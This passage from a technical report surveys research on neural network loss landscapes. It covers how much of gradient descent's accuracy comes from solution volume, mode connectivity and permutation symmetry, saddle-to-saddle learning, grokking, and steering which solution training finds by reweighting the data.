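The walk is drawn away from crowded cells until g matches their true relative sizes, so it can reach networks that blind guessing would never find. The longest run took 645 hours. Among the networks that fit every training image, the test accuracy with the largest count is what random sampling would almost always return. For the smallest architecture, the accuracies were:

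| Training images | Random network | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

The advantage of gradient descent over random networks fell from 30.2 to 13.5 points on MNIST and from 27.1 to 9.1 on Fashion-MNIST. The gap also shrank in most of the other comparisons, but for a deeper network on MNIST it grew from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. Mingard and colleagues had also found that SGD and the Gaussian process agreed more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

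Whether gradient descent's advantage fades with more training images depends on the measure. The gap in percentage points shrinks, partly because both methods make fewer errors. On MNIST, the random network makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4.

Even with 600 training images, gradient training was 5 to 14 percentage points more accurate than random sampling in every case, so volume alone did not explain its accuracy. Volume did explain much of it, since a network chosen at random from those that fit 600 digits still classified three quarters of new digits correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. Pakman and colleagues warn that networks with weights of 1 and −1 differ from ordinary ones. They also compared accuracies rather than individual functions, so the experiment does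 not show whether gradient descent and random sampling would make the same mistakes.

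## Are the solutions connected?

Two networks can have the same low loss and still lie on opposite sides of a region where the loss is much higher. In the two-weight network, (2, ½) and (½, 2) are both exact fits. The loss is 0.16 at their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), but it stays at zero along the hyperbola that connects them. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are on different branches of the hyperbola, and any path between them has to cross the line x + y = 0, where the loss is at least ½.

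The loss barrier of a path is the most that the loss rises above its value at the path's ends. Researchers often call trained solutions modes, and mode connectivity means that a low-loss path joins modes from separate training runs. Until 2018, the solutions of large networks looked isolated, because the loss is usually high on the straight line between two of them.

### Curved paths between trained networks

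Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of networks from different random starts and joined each pair with a curve:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the fixed parameters of the two trained networks, and t runs from 0 to 1. The control point θ is a third full set of parameters, and the curve bends towards it. θ was trained by repeatedly picking a random t, computing the gradient of the loss at φ(t) and moving θ to lower that loss. For the exact fits (2, ½) and (½, 2), the control point (0.75, 0.75) keeps the loss below 0.0002 along the whole curve.

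The table gives the highest training loss (including weight decay) on each path, with the highest test error in brackets:

| Network and dataset | Trained networks | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.040 (7.0%) | 2.57 (90%) | 0.040 (7.0%) |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (5.7%) | 2.61 (80%) | 0.022 (6.2%) |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.141 (29.9%) | 4.94 (99%) | 0.141 (31.2%) |
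| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.080 (24.4%) | 5.53 (99%) | 0.098 (26.1%) |

In the middle of some of the straight lines, the networks did no better than random guessing. The curves had almost no barrier, although the first three were only 1.5 to 2.1 times as long as the corresponding straight lines. More than one such curve can join the same two networks. Two searches for a path of two straight segments between the same pair of VGG-16 networks found bends 29.6 apart, while the networks themselves were 50 apart.

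In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) independently found such paths with a method from molecular physics. They began with a chain of points on the straight line between two minima. Each point moved downhill, but only at right angles to the chain, so it could not slide towards either end. They then re-spaced the points evenly and added new ones wherever the loss between two neighbours was much higher than expected. The search can miss a better path, so the highest loss on the final chain is only an upper limit on how high the loss must rise between the two minima.

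Whether these paths count as flat depends on what the loss along them is compared with. For a 100-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-10, the average training loss rose from 0.0005 at the ends to 0.0026 at the highest point, and the test error rose from 4.9% to 5.1%. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, the training loss rose from 0.043 to 0.298. This peak is small compared with an untrained network's loss of 4.6, but it is about seven times the loss at the ends, and training had already brought the loss below it about halfway through the run. Overall, the rise in loss along the paths shrank as networks became wider and deeper.

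*Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* (2018) found similar curves between networks trained in different ways. *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021) found low-loss volumes that connect many networks at once. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) presented a method for reliably finding low-loss paths, and suggested that all the solutions SGD finds may belong to one connected set. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) extends the results to generative models and to contrastive models, which learn by comparing examples.

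### How wide must a network be?

There is a proof that the solutions are connected for very wide networks. A sublevel set contains every parameter setting whose loss is at or below a given level. If all sublevel sets are connected, any two settings are joined by a path along which the loss never exceeds the higher of their two losses.

*On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2019) proved this for N distinct training examples when the first hidden layer has at least 2N units and each later layer is narrower than the one before. The loss must be convex in the network's outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are. The activation can be leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs, but not ordinary ReLU. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) reduced the required width from 2N to N + 1, which is still 50,001 units for the 50,000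 training images of CIFAR-10.

The extra unit helps in much the same way as when it connects reordered copies of one solution. It can also join the two branches of the two-weight network, which has one example and one hidden unit. With a second unit, the output becomes x₁y₁ + x₂y₂. Start with the first unit at (1, 1) and the second at (0, 0):

1. Raise x₂ to 1. The output stays at 1 because y₂ is zero.
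2. Lower y₁ to 0 while raising y₂ to 1 at the same rate.
3. Change x₁ from 1 to −1, which has no effect while y₁ is zero.
4. Lower y₁ to −1 and y₂ to 0 at the same rate.
5. Lower x₂ to 0.

The first unit is now at (−1, −1), and the loss was zero throughout. The general proof uses the same kind of exchange. When a layer has more units than there are training examples, at least one unit's outputs on those examples are a weighted sum of the other units' outputs, so the other units can replace its contribution.

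With only N units, the exact fits can be disconnected. In Nguyen's counterexample, the network has one hidden layer and at least as many outputs as hidden units, and every exact fit needs an invertible matrix of hidden outputs. Swapping two units changes the sign of this matrix's determinant, so any path between the two orderings would have to pass through a point where the determinant is zero and the fit fails. In other settings, fewer units are enough to connect the exact fits. *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026) analyses a special type of two-layer ReLU network whose exact fits form two separate pieces at width 2 and one connected piece at width 3 or more.

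*When Are Solutions Connected in Deep Networks?* (Nguyen, Bréchet and Mondelli, 2021) proves that certain pairs of solutions are connected in networks with only on the order of √N units in each of the last two hidden layers, where N is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples and ten outputs, the theorem requires roughly 2,900 units in each. One condition on the solutions is that half the units in the last hidden layer must provide features that can fit the data nearly as well as all of them. The other solution can then be built up in the remaining units along the path.

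Nguyen notes that connected sublevel sets do not guarantee that gradient descent reaches a global minimum from every initialisation. Connectedness also does not restrict which functions the solutions compute. If a network is wide enough for the theorem to apply, a low-loss path joins every solution that generalises well to every solution that generalises badly, including any that gradient descent would reach from a deliberately bad initialisation.

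### Straight lines from a shared checkpoint

A low-loss curve between two networks is a weak sign that they are similar, because the curve's control point has millions of adjustable numbers. Checking whether loss stays low along a straight line is a stricter test, since the line has nothing to adjust. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used this test in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* to find out when the random order of the training data stops mattering.

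They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training the copies with different data orders and different random augmentation. They then measured the error along the straight line between the final networks. If the highest error was less than 2 points above the average of the two ends, they counted the network as stable from step k. By this measure, using test error, networks became stable early:

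| Network and dataset | Stable from | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | Start | 0% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

For every network except LeNet, when copies were made at the very start of training, the error along the straight line between their final weights rose to the level of random guessing. For these networks, the initial weights therefore did not determine which linearly connected region a run reached. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that even extremely small changes early in training make runs diverge, and that this sensitivity fades quickly.

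Later copies also have less time left to move apart. To rule out this explanation, Frankle and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length run with the learning-rate schedule restarted, and the results did not change. The ImageNet results are less clear. Measured by training error, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 had not become stable by the last checkpoint they tested.

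### Reordering the units

The straight line between two networks can cross a high loss barrier just because the networks store the same units in a different order. Suppose a network computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), using two hidden units with incoming weights 1 and −1. A second network has the same units in the opposite order, with incoming weights −1 and 1. Halfway between them, both incoming weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every input. If we swap the second network's units, the two networks become identical and the barrier disappears.

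According to *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022), Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that any two solutions found by SGD are linearly connected after a suitable reordering of units. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves a weaker statement for deep linear networks with invertible square weight matrices and at least two units per layer. The exact fits of such a network form separate pieces because the determinants of the weight matrices cannot change sign along a continuous path of exact fits. Swapping two units changes the sign of a determinant, so a possibly curved path of exact fits can join any two of them after a suitable reordering.

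*Git Re-Basin* (2022) presents three algorithms for finding good reorderings of real networks. One of them, weight matching, needs no data. It compares the weights of every unit in one network with those of every unit in the other, and pairs the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible. For example, take two units A and B in one network and two units C and D in the other:

| | C | D |
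|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Pairing A with C, the most similar pair, leaves B with D, for a total similarity of 1.0. The best pairing is A with D and B with C, for a total of 1.6. Finding the best pairing is called the linear assignment problem, and computers can solve it exactly without trying every ordering. In a deep network, reordering one layer also rearranges the incoming weights of the next, so the algorithm returns to each layer until the pairings stop changing.

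After matching, the straight line between two large ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 had no barrier. But the method failed for thin networks, so *Git Re-Basin* concludes that reordering is only part of the explanation. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) notes that ResNet-20 had to be 32 times its usual width for the method to work.

Even where matching works, the solutions need not all come from one region. That would require one ordering of each network that works for all pairs at once. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that the evidence supports only a separate reordering for each pair. If we reorder networks B and C to match A, the line between B and C can still have a barrier. The paper found that barriers among three networks shrink as width increases, so orderings that work for all pairs may exist for very wide networks.

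Width may matter more than reordering neurons. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* reports that sufficiently wide networks become linearly connected with their neurons in the original order. The experiments rescale the averaged network's outputs before converting them to probabilities, which changes its confidence but not its predicted classes. At these widths, the averaged network behaves like an ensemble, which combines the original networks' predictions. A low barrier between wide networks is therefore weak evidence that they are reordered versions of similar solutions.

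### Transformers and language models

Reordering often fails to remove the barriers between transformers, which also have other symmetries. In a standard attention layer, the scores that control how tokens influence each other depend on the product of two weight matrices. Multiplying one matrix by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse leaves the product unchanged, much like multiplying x and dividing y by the same number in the two-weight network. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) accounts for such symmetries and reports straight paths with little or no barrier between independently trained GPT-2 models, and between independently trained vision transformers.

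*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) studies transformers in which a layer contains several subnetworks, called experts. It matches the experts of two fine-tuned models, then the units within each pair of experts, and finds low-loss straight paths between the models. The language models in such tests are small by current standards. For example, *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) tests a 12-layer GPT-2.

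Other work explores the surroundings of a single model. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, randomly changed the models' weights and found that performance barely changed within a region around the original weights, but the models' abilities collapsed outside it. This region was larger in larger models, although performance still fell sharply in the worst directions. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning preserves a model's earlier abilities if it stays inside the region. These measurements do not show whether models from separate pretraining runs are connected.

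Fine-tuning from a shared pretrained model should make linear connectivity more likely, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights little. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for combining models, reports that it does. But there are exceptions, and they can have large effects on behaviour.

### Fine-tuned classifiers that use different rules

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) examined the fine-tuned BERT models that McCoy and colleagues had tested on HANS. They compared the five models that relied least on the word-overlap shortcut with the five that relied on it most. The loss on held-out MNLI pairs stayed low along straight lines between models in the same group, but rose to a barrier between models from different groups.

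They sorted all the models by the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any part of the line between two models. Suppose the loss is 1 at both ends and falls to 0.2 in two places, but rises to 0.8 between them. The line as a whole has no barrier, but the convexity gap is 0.6. The models formed two clusters, with small gaps between models in the same cluster.

The models in the two clusters use different shortcuts, and neither group has simply learned the correct rule. Models in the smaller cluster treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. Those in the larger cluster use grammar, but tend to predict that a sentence implies any clause it contains. For instance, they might predict that "If the lawyer slept, the doctor left" implies "The lawyer slept".

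A model's cluster predicted its accuracy on the word-overlap test much better than its sharpness did. Juneja and colleagues also found clusters among models fine-tuned to recognise duplicate questions, and models in different clusters handled changes in word order differently. As fine-tuning continued, some models near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster, while those near the centre of either cluster settled more firmly there.

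The clusters also differed in accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs, so the models were not perfectly matched. The barriers appear in held-out loss along straight lines, so a curved low-loss path might still join the clusters. Juneja and colleagues call the clusters basins, but two clusters could belong to the same basin as this report uses the term.

### Does curvature or connectivity predict test accuracy?

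*Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes* compares the two kinds of measure directly. In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues trained ResNet18s of different widths on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes, five times per setting. They also varied the amount of data and the share of random labels, and tested other networks, including transformers for translation.

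To measure connectivity, they fitted a curve between two trained networks and found the point where the training error differed most from the two networks' average error. They then subtracted the error at that point from the average. If both networks have 0% error and the curve peaks at 12%, the result is −12. A value near zero means the networks are well connected, and a positive value means training had not found good solutions.

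Test accuracy was highest where the solutions were well connected, flat and similar in their outputs. Curvature alone did not predict accuracy. In the main experiment, some settings had almost the same sharpness but different accuracy, and the less accurate networks were poorly connected. Training on noisy labels could also produce flat solutions that generalised badly. Small networks and poor data tended to produce poor connectivity, and training to zero loss could then reduce test accuracy.

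These are correlations, and width and data quality can affect accuracy for other reasons. Connectivity also describes a whole training setup, so it cannot be used to judge which of two connected networks is better. In some settings, Yang and colleagues found well-connected networks that gave dissimilar outputs.

### Does training follow the paths?

The networks along a low-loss path can make different predictions, as Garipov and colleagues showed with ensembles of ResNet-164s on CIFAR-100. Two separately trained networks each had an error of about 24.4%, and averaging their predictions reduced it to 22.0%. Averaging the predictions of 50 networks along a path between them reduced it to 21.0%, the same as for an ensemble of three separately trained networks. Averaging would not have helped if all the networks on the path computed the same function.

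The existence of a low-loss path also does not show that training moves along it. Gradient descent does not move along a path where the loss is constant. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) finds that the curvature typically rises away from the ends of a path, even where the loss is almost flat. SGD noise then tends to drive the weights back towards the flatter ends, which can create an effective barrier on a path with no loss barrier.

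The effect can be very strong in high dimensions, as it was for two equally deep minima under constant noise. If the loss is constant along the path and the curvature in each of 1,000 perpendicular directions is 10% higher in the middle than at the ends, a run spends only 1.1⁻⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻²¹ times as long near a point in the middle as near an end. Raising the temperature does not change this ratio, because it widens the distribution around every point on the path by the same factor.

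## When during training is the solution decided?

Two copies of a ResNet-20 end up linearly connected if they separate after the first 3% of training, but not if they separate at the start, so something in those first steps must determine which region a run ends in. One mechanism that theorists understand well is that training passes close to saddles, where small differences between weights grow into large ones.

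### Plateaus and drops

Put two copies of the two-weight network side by side. The first has the product a = x₁y₁ with target 3, the second has the product b = x₂y₂ with target 1, and the loss is ½(3 − a)² + ½(1 − b)². If all four weights start at 0.001, gradient flow gives

da/dt = 2a(3 − a)

db/dt = 2b(1 − b)

While both products are tiny, a grows like e^(6t) and b only like e^(2t):

| Time | a | b | Loss |
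|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.00005 | 4.55 |
| 3 | 2.87 | 0.0004 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.003 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 0.90 | 0.005 |

The run starts near the saddle where all the weights are zero. It then spends a while near a second saddle, where the first copy fits its target but the second still outputs almost nothing. Researchers call this pattern of plateaus and drops in the loss saddle-to-saddle learning.

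*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) proves a general version of the first step for two-layer linear networks. The growth rates are the singular values s₁ > s₂ > ... of the correlation matrix between inputs and targets. If the weights start at size ε, by the time the fastest component reaches order 1, the others have only reached order ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). In the example this is 0.001^(2/3) = 0.01, and starting from 0.000001 gives 0.0001. Smaller starting weights therefore bring the network closer to a rank-one matrix at its first stop. If the two largest singular values are equal, both components grow together and there is no plateau between them.

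The order of learning affects the final solution when the faster components can fit the data without the slower ones. When the diagonal network started with small weights, the faster coefficient fitted the example almost alone. Growth then stopped, so the network ended close to a sparse solution.

Zhang and colleagues extend the picture to convolutional and attention layers. Stationary points of a narrow network reappear in a wider one when we split a unit or add a spare one, where a unit can be a neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head. Gradient flow also preserves the redundancy of zero units, identical units, and pairs of ReLU units whose weights differ by a positive factor. If a run leaves a saddle close to a set of weights with such redundant units, the network behaves like a narrow one with one more unit than before, until the run reaches the next saddle. "Simple" then means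 exactly that few units suffice, which corresponds to low rank in a linear network, few kinks in a ReLU network, and few heads in an attention model.

Linear networks leave a saddle in this way when the data have unequal singular values. In networks with squared hidden units, the starting weights cause it instead. Near zero, a unit's weight in these networks grows at a rate proportional to its square. In suitable time units, a weight that starts at 0.002 shoots up at time 500, when one that started at 0.001 has only reached 0.002. One unit therefore grows large while the others stay small, and the random start determines which. Zhang and colleagues describe their arguments for this part as heuristic. They also note that the same architectures can learn without plateaus from a different initialisation.

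For deep ReLU networks, the theory covers only the first saddle. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* proves that along the best direction of escape from zero, the largest singular value of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times every other. This guarantees only a factor of 2 in layer 16, which is much weaker than showing that the layer has rank one. The paper suggests that further saddles follow but does not prove it.

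Sometimes the theory also predicts how long learning will take. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* defines the leap of a function, which for inputs of 1 and −1 is roughly the largest number of new variables the network must learn at once. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 1, because each term adds one variable to those already learned, while x₁x₂x₃ alone has leap 3. The paper conjectures that SGD with d inputs needs about d² steps for a leap of 1 or 2 and d^leap steps for larger leaps. With 1,000 inputs, SGD would need about a million steps for the first function and a billion for the second, ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper proves a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks, Gaussian data and a modified form of SGD.

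### Tiny changes early in training

Saddles could also explain why, as Kwok and colleagues found, extremely small changes make runs diverge if they come early enough. If the two-weight network with target 1 starts at (0.1, −0.099999), x + y starts at one millionth and grows roughly like e^t, and the run ends on the positive branch. Lowering y by two millionths at the start sends the run to the negative branch instead. By time 10, x + y has grown to about 0.022, and changing the branch takes a push about 22,000 times as large as at the start. The sensitivity therefore fades quickly even though the landscape has not changed.

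Experiments of this kind can show that the outcome was still open at one training step and much less open at a later one, but not which solution either run will reach. Separate runs can also end up with different weights but learn the same function, as the two branches illustrate.

The effect of a training example also depends on when the network sees it. Lee and colleagues trained a deep linear network on a small table of animals, plants and their features. It learned to tell animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, then finer distinctions. Training on "dog" initially helped the network with "sparrow", since both are animals, but hurt its performance on "sparrow" later, when it was learning to separate mammals from birds. They derived this shift from help to harm from the model's equations and confirmed it by retraining with individual examples left out. When they removed an example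 for only a short stretch of training, the damage was greatest at the stage where their measure of the example's influence peaked.

### More data and more training

A learner can also move from simple to complex functions as its training set grows, which is different from doing so during a single run. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, which minimizes the bits needed to describe a rule plus the bits needed to correct its errors. Suppose a shortcut takes 20 bits to describe and 0.5 bits per label to correct, while the correct rule takes 500 bits to describe and 0.1 bits per label to correct. The shortcut takes fewer bits in total below 1,200 examples, and the correct rule takes fewer above that. On a partly synthetic benchmark, the features that networks relied on changed with training set size in the same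 order as an ideal compressor's.

The free energy formula implies similar switches for a Bayesian learner. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared these with the sudden changes in SGD runs, using a network small enough to analyse exactly. It compresses six inputs, of which only one is nonzero at a time, into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. Each input gets a direction in the plane. At many stationary points, the directions in use point to the corners of a regular polygon:

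| Stationary point | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, sixth input ignored | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon, with a positive bias for the sixth input | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

Here λ is half the number of constrained directions in parameter space. The network has 18 parameters, and rotating the hexagon does not change the loss, so 17 directions are constrained and λ = 8.5. In the first pentagon, the two weights and the bias of the ignored input can also vary freely, which leaves 14 constrained directions and λ = 7.

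Using the local geometry, the formula predicted that the posterior would switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior for different amounts of data, the switch came between 600 and 700, so the prediction worked at a modest n. Below about 400 examples, they could no longer classify the samples reliably.

They then ran SGD with 1,000 examples, enough for the posterior to favour the hexagon. The runs paused at the loss levels of the known stationary points, and each drop in loss came with a rise in the estimated λ. So SGD and the posterior share stopping points, and both move towards lower loss and higher λ. But Chen and colleagues never saw a run go from the pentagon to the hexagon, as the posterior does. Some runs went from the first pentagon to the second, which has the same λ as the hexagon but a higher loss. To leading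 order, the posterior therefore favours the hexagon over the second pentagon at every n.

Chen and colleagues propose that whenever SGD moves from one solution to another, there is some amount of data at which the second becomes more probable than the first in the posterior. Their analysis supports this for six of the eight kinds of move they observed and is inconclusive for the other two. The second solution need not be the most probable overall, so the hypothesis rules out some moves but doesn't predict which of the others SGD will make. The runs started near a chosen high-loss point or from samples of the posterior for 100 examples, so they can't be used to estimate how often training from ordinary random weights would end at each polygon.

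### Grokking

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and much later begins to generalise, while its training loss stays close to zero. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* studies this as a move between two solutions. Its main experiment trained a network with 1,024 squared hidden units to add numbers modulo 53, using 100 random seeds, and estimated λ throughout training from the training data alone. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost at once. The estimate of λ rose and then fell, and accuracy on new pairs rose sharply during the fall.

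The paper concludes that training moves from a memorising region with higher λ to a generalising one with lower λ, but its formulas do not support that order. For this network they give λ between about 2,783 and 27,136 for the memorising solution and 80,896 for the generalising one. These values are not comparable, because the first formula holds the hidden layer fixed and the second counts both layers. The second value is probably also too high. Its formula assumes that the task constrains 161,792 directions, but 53 outputs on all 2,809 pairs of numbers can constrain at most 148,877. The paper calls 80,896 a reference value that trained networks may fall below. The claim that λ falls therefore rests on the curve of measured estimates, which depend on the sampler's settings.

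Even a correct ranking would not explain the delay, because the number of examples, and therefore the free energy of each solution, stays the same during training. The paper states that it does not derive the timing. It does report that higher learning rates correlate with a shorter delay and a lower peak in λ.

A linear model shows that a long delay needs neither a barrier nor a change in λ. Take the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, let the correct weights be (1, 2), and train on the single example (1, 2) with target 5. Start at (20, −10), with a weight decay of 0.001. Gradient flow fits the example to within 1% by time 0.9, when the weights are close to (21, −8). On the new input (1, 0), where the answer should be 1, the output is then about 21. Weight decay slowly moves the weights along the line of exact fits, and the output follows

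1 + 20e^(−0.001t)

It comes within 0.1 of the right answer at about time 5,300. Doubling the weight decay would halve the wait. Every exact fit on the training example has λ = ½, so here the timing depends only on the update rule and the starting weights. The improvement is gradual, though it would look sudden if we counted only answers within 0.1 as correct. Real networks that grok also change their internal features, which this model cannot do. As the grokking paper notes, Miller and colleagues (2024) observed similar behaviour in linear regression, and Žunkovič and Ilievski (2024) derived the distribution of grokking times in models simple enough to solve.

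### Stages in small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked the estimated λ while training two transformers, a small language model and a model that learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. In both, training fell into distinct periods according to how the estimate was changing, and these periods coincided with changes in the network's internal structure and behaviour. They call this suggestive evidence that the two are linked.

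The result extends the staircases in Chen and colleagues' toy model to networks that nobody can analyse exactly. But we cannot predict from the value of λ at one checkpoint which structure will form next, or whether another seed would form a different one.

### Steering the solution through the data

Changing the outcome on purpose is a harder test than describing it, and Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tried to do so by reweighting the training data. They sample weights around networks that are already trained to estimate how a chosen measurement of the network, such as the λ of a particular solution, would change if a given training example counted slightly more. They then invert this relationship to find which examples to add or remove for a desired change.

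Wang and Murfet's first experiment used the same language model as Hoogland and colleagues, which has 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads. Such models typically form an induction circuit, in which one head finds the previous occurrence of the current word and another copies the word that followed it. They identified the tokens most strongly tied to this circuit and retrained the model with those tokens given a weight of zero, one, two or four, using four seeds for each. With a weight of zero, the circuit almost never formed. At higher weights it formed sooner, and models with a weight of four often had three induction heads, compared with one or sometimes two normally. However, almost any theory of learning would predict the result at a weight of zero, since a network won't develop a skill that training no longer rewards.

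The second experiment is more informative because two algorithms fit the training data perfectly. The task is to classify strings of parentheses as correctly nested or not. The training set leaves out strings like `)(`, which have equal numbers of each parenthesis in an invalid order, so a network can learn either to check the nesting or just to compare the two counts. Testing it on the omitted strings shows which it learned. With ordinary training, most networks learned to compare the counts.

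Wang and Murfet measured 30 trained networks to find the examples that affected the λ of the two algorithms most differently. They generated more strings of each type, added them to the data, and trained 100 new networks on each version:

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With extra strings that are valid except for two closing parentheses at the end | 0.4% |
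| With extra strings that have nearly equal counts and a mostly invalid order | 49.7% |

Both algorithms give the same answers on all the added strings, so the labels did not favour either. With the first kind of string, all 100 networks learned to count, as Wang and Murfet had predicted. The second kind also moved the results in the predicted direction, but for an unexpected reason. Wang and Murfet had chosen those strings to raise the λ of counting, but λ fell for both algorithms, and much further for nesting. They suggest that the added data changed the distribution too much for a method based on very small changes.

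The method predicted the direction of both shifts before the new networks were trained, which none of the studies of grokking or developmental stages did. It did not predict what share of networks would learn each algorithm, and it needed trained examples of both algorithms. Its success also does not show that posterior weight decides the outcome. Wang and Murfet assume that SGD tends to find the solutions the posterior favours, which they call a hypothesis. Adding strings to the data also changes every gradient from the first step, so the same shift could occur because one algorithm became quicker to learn.
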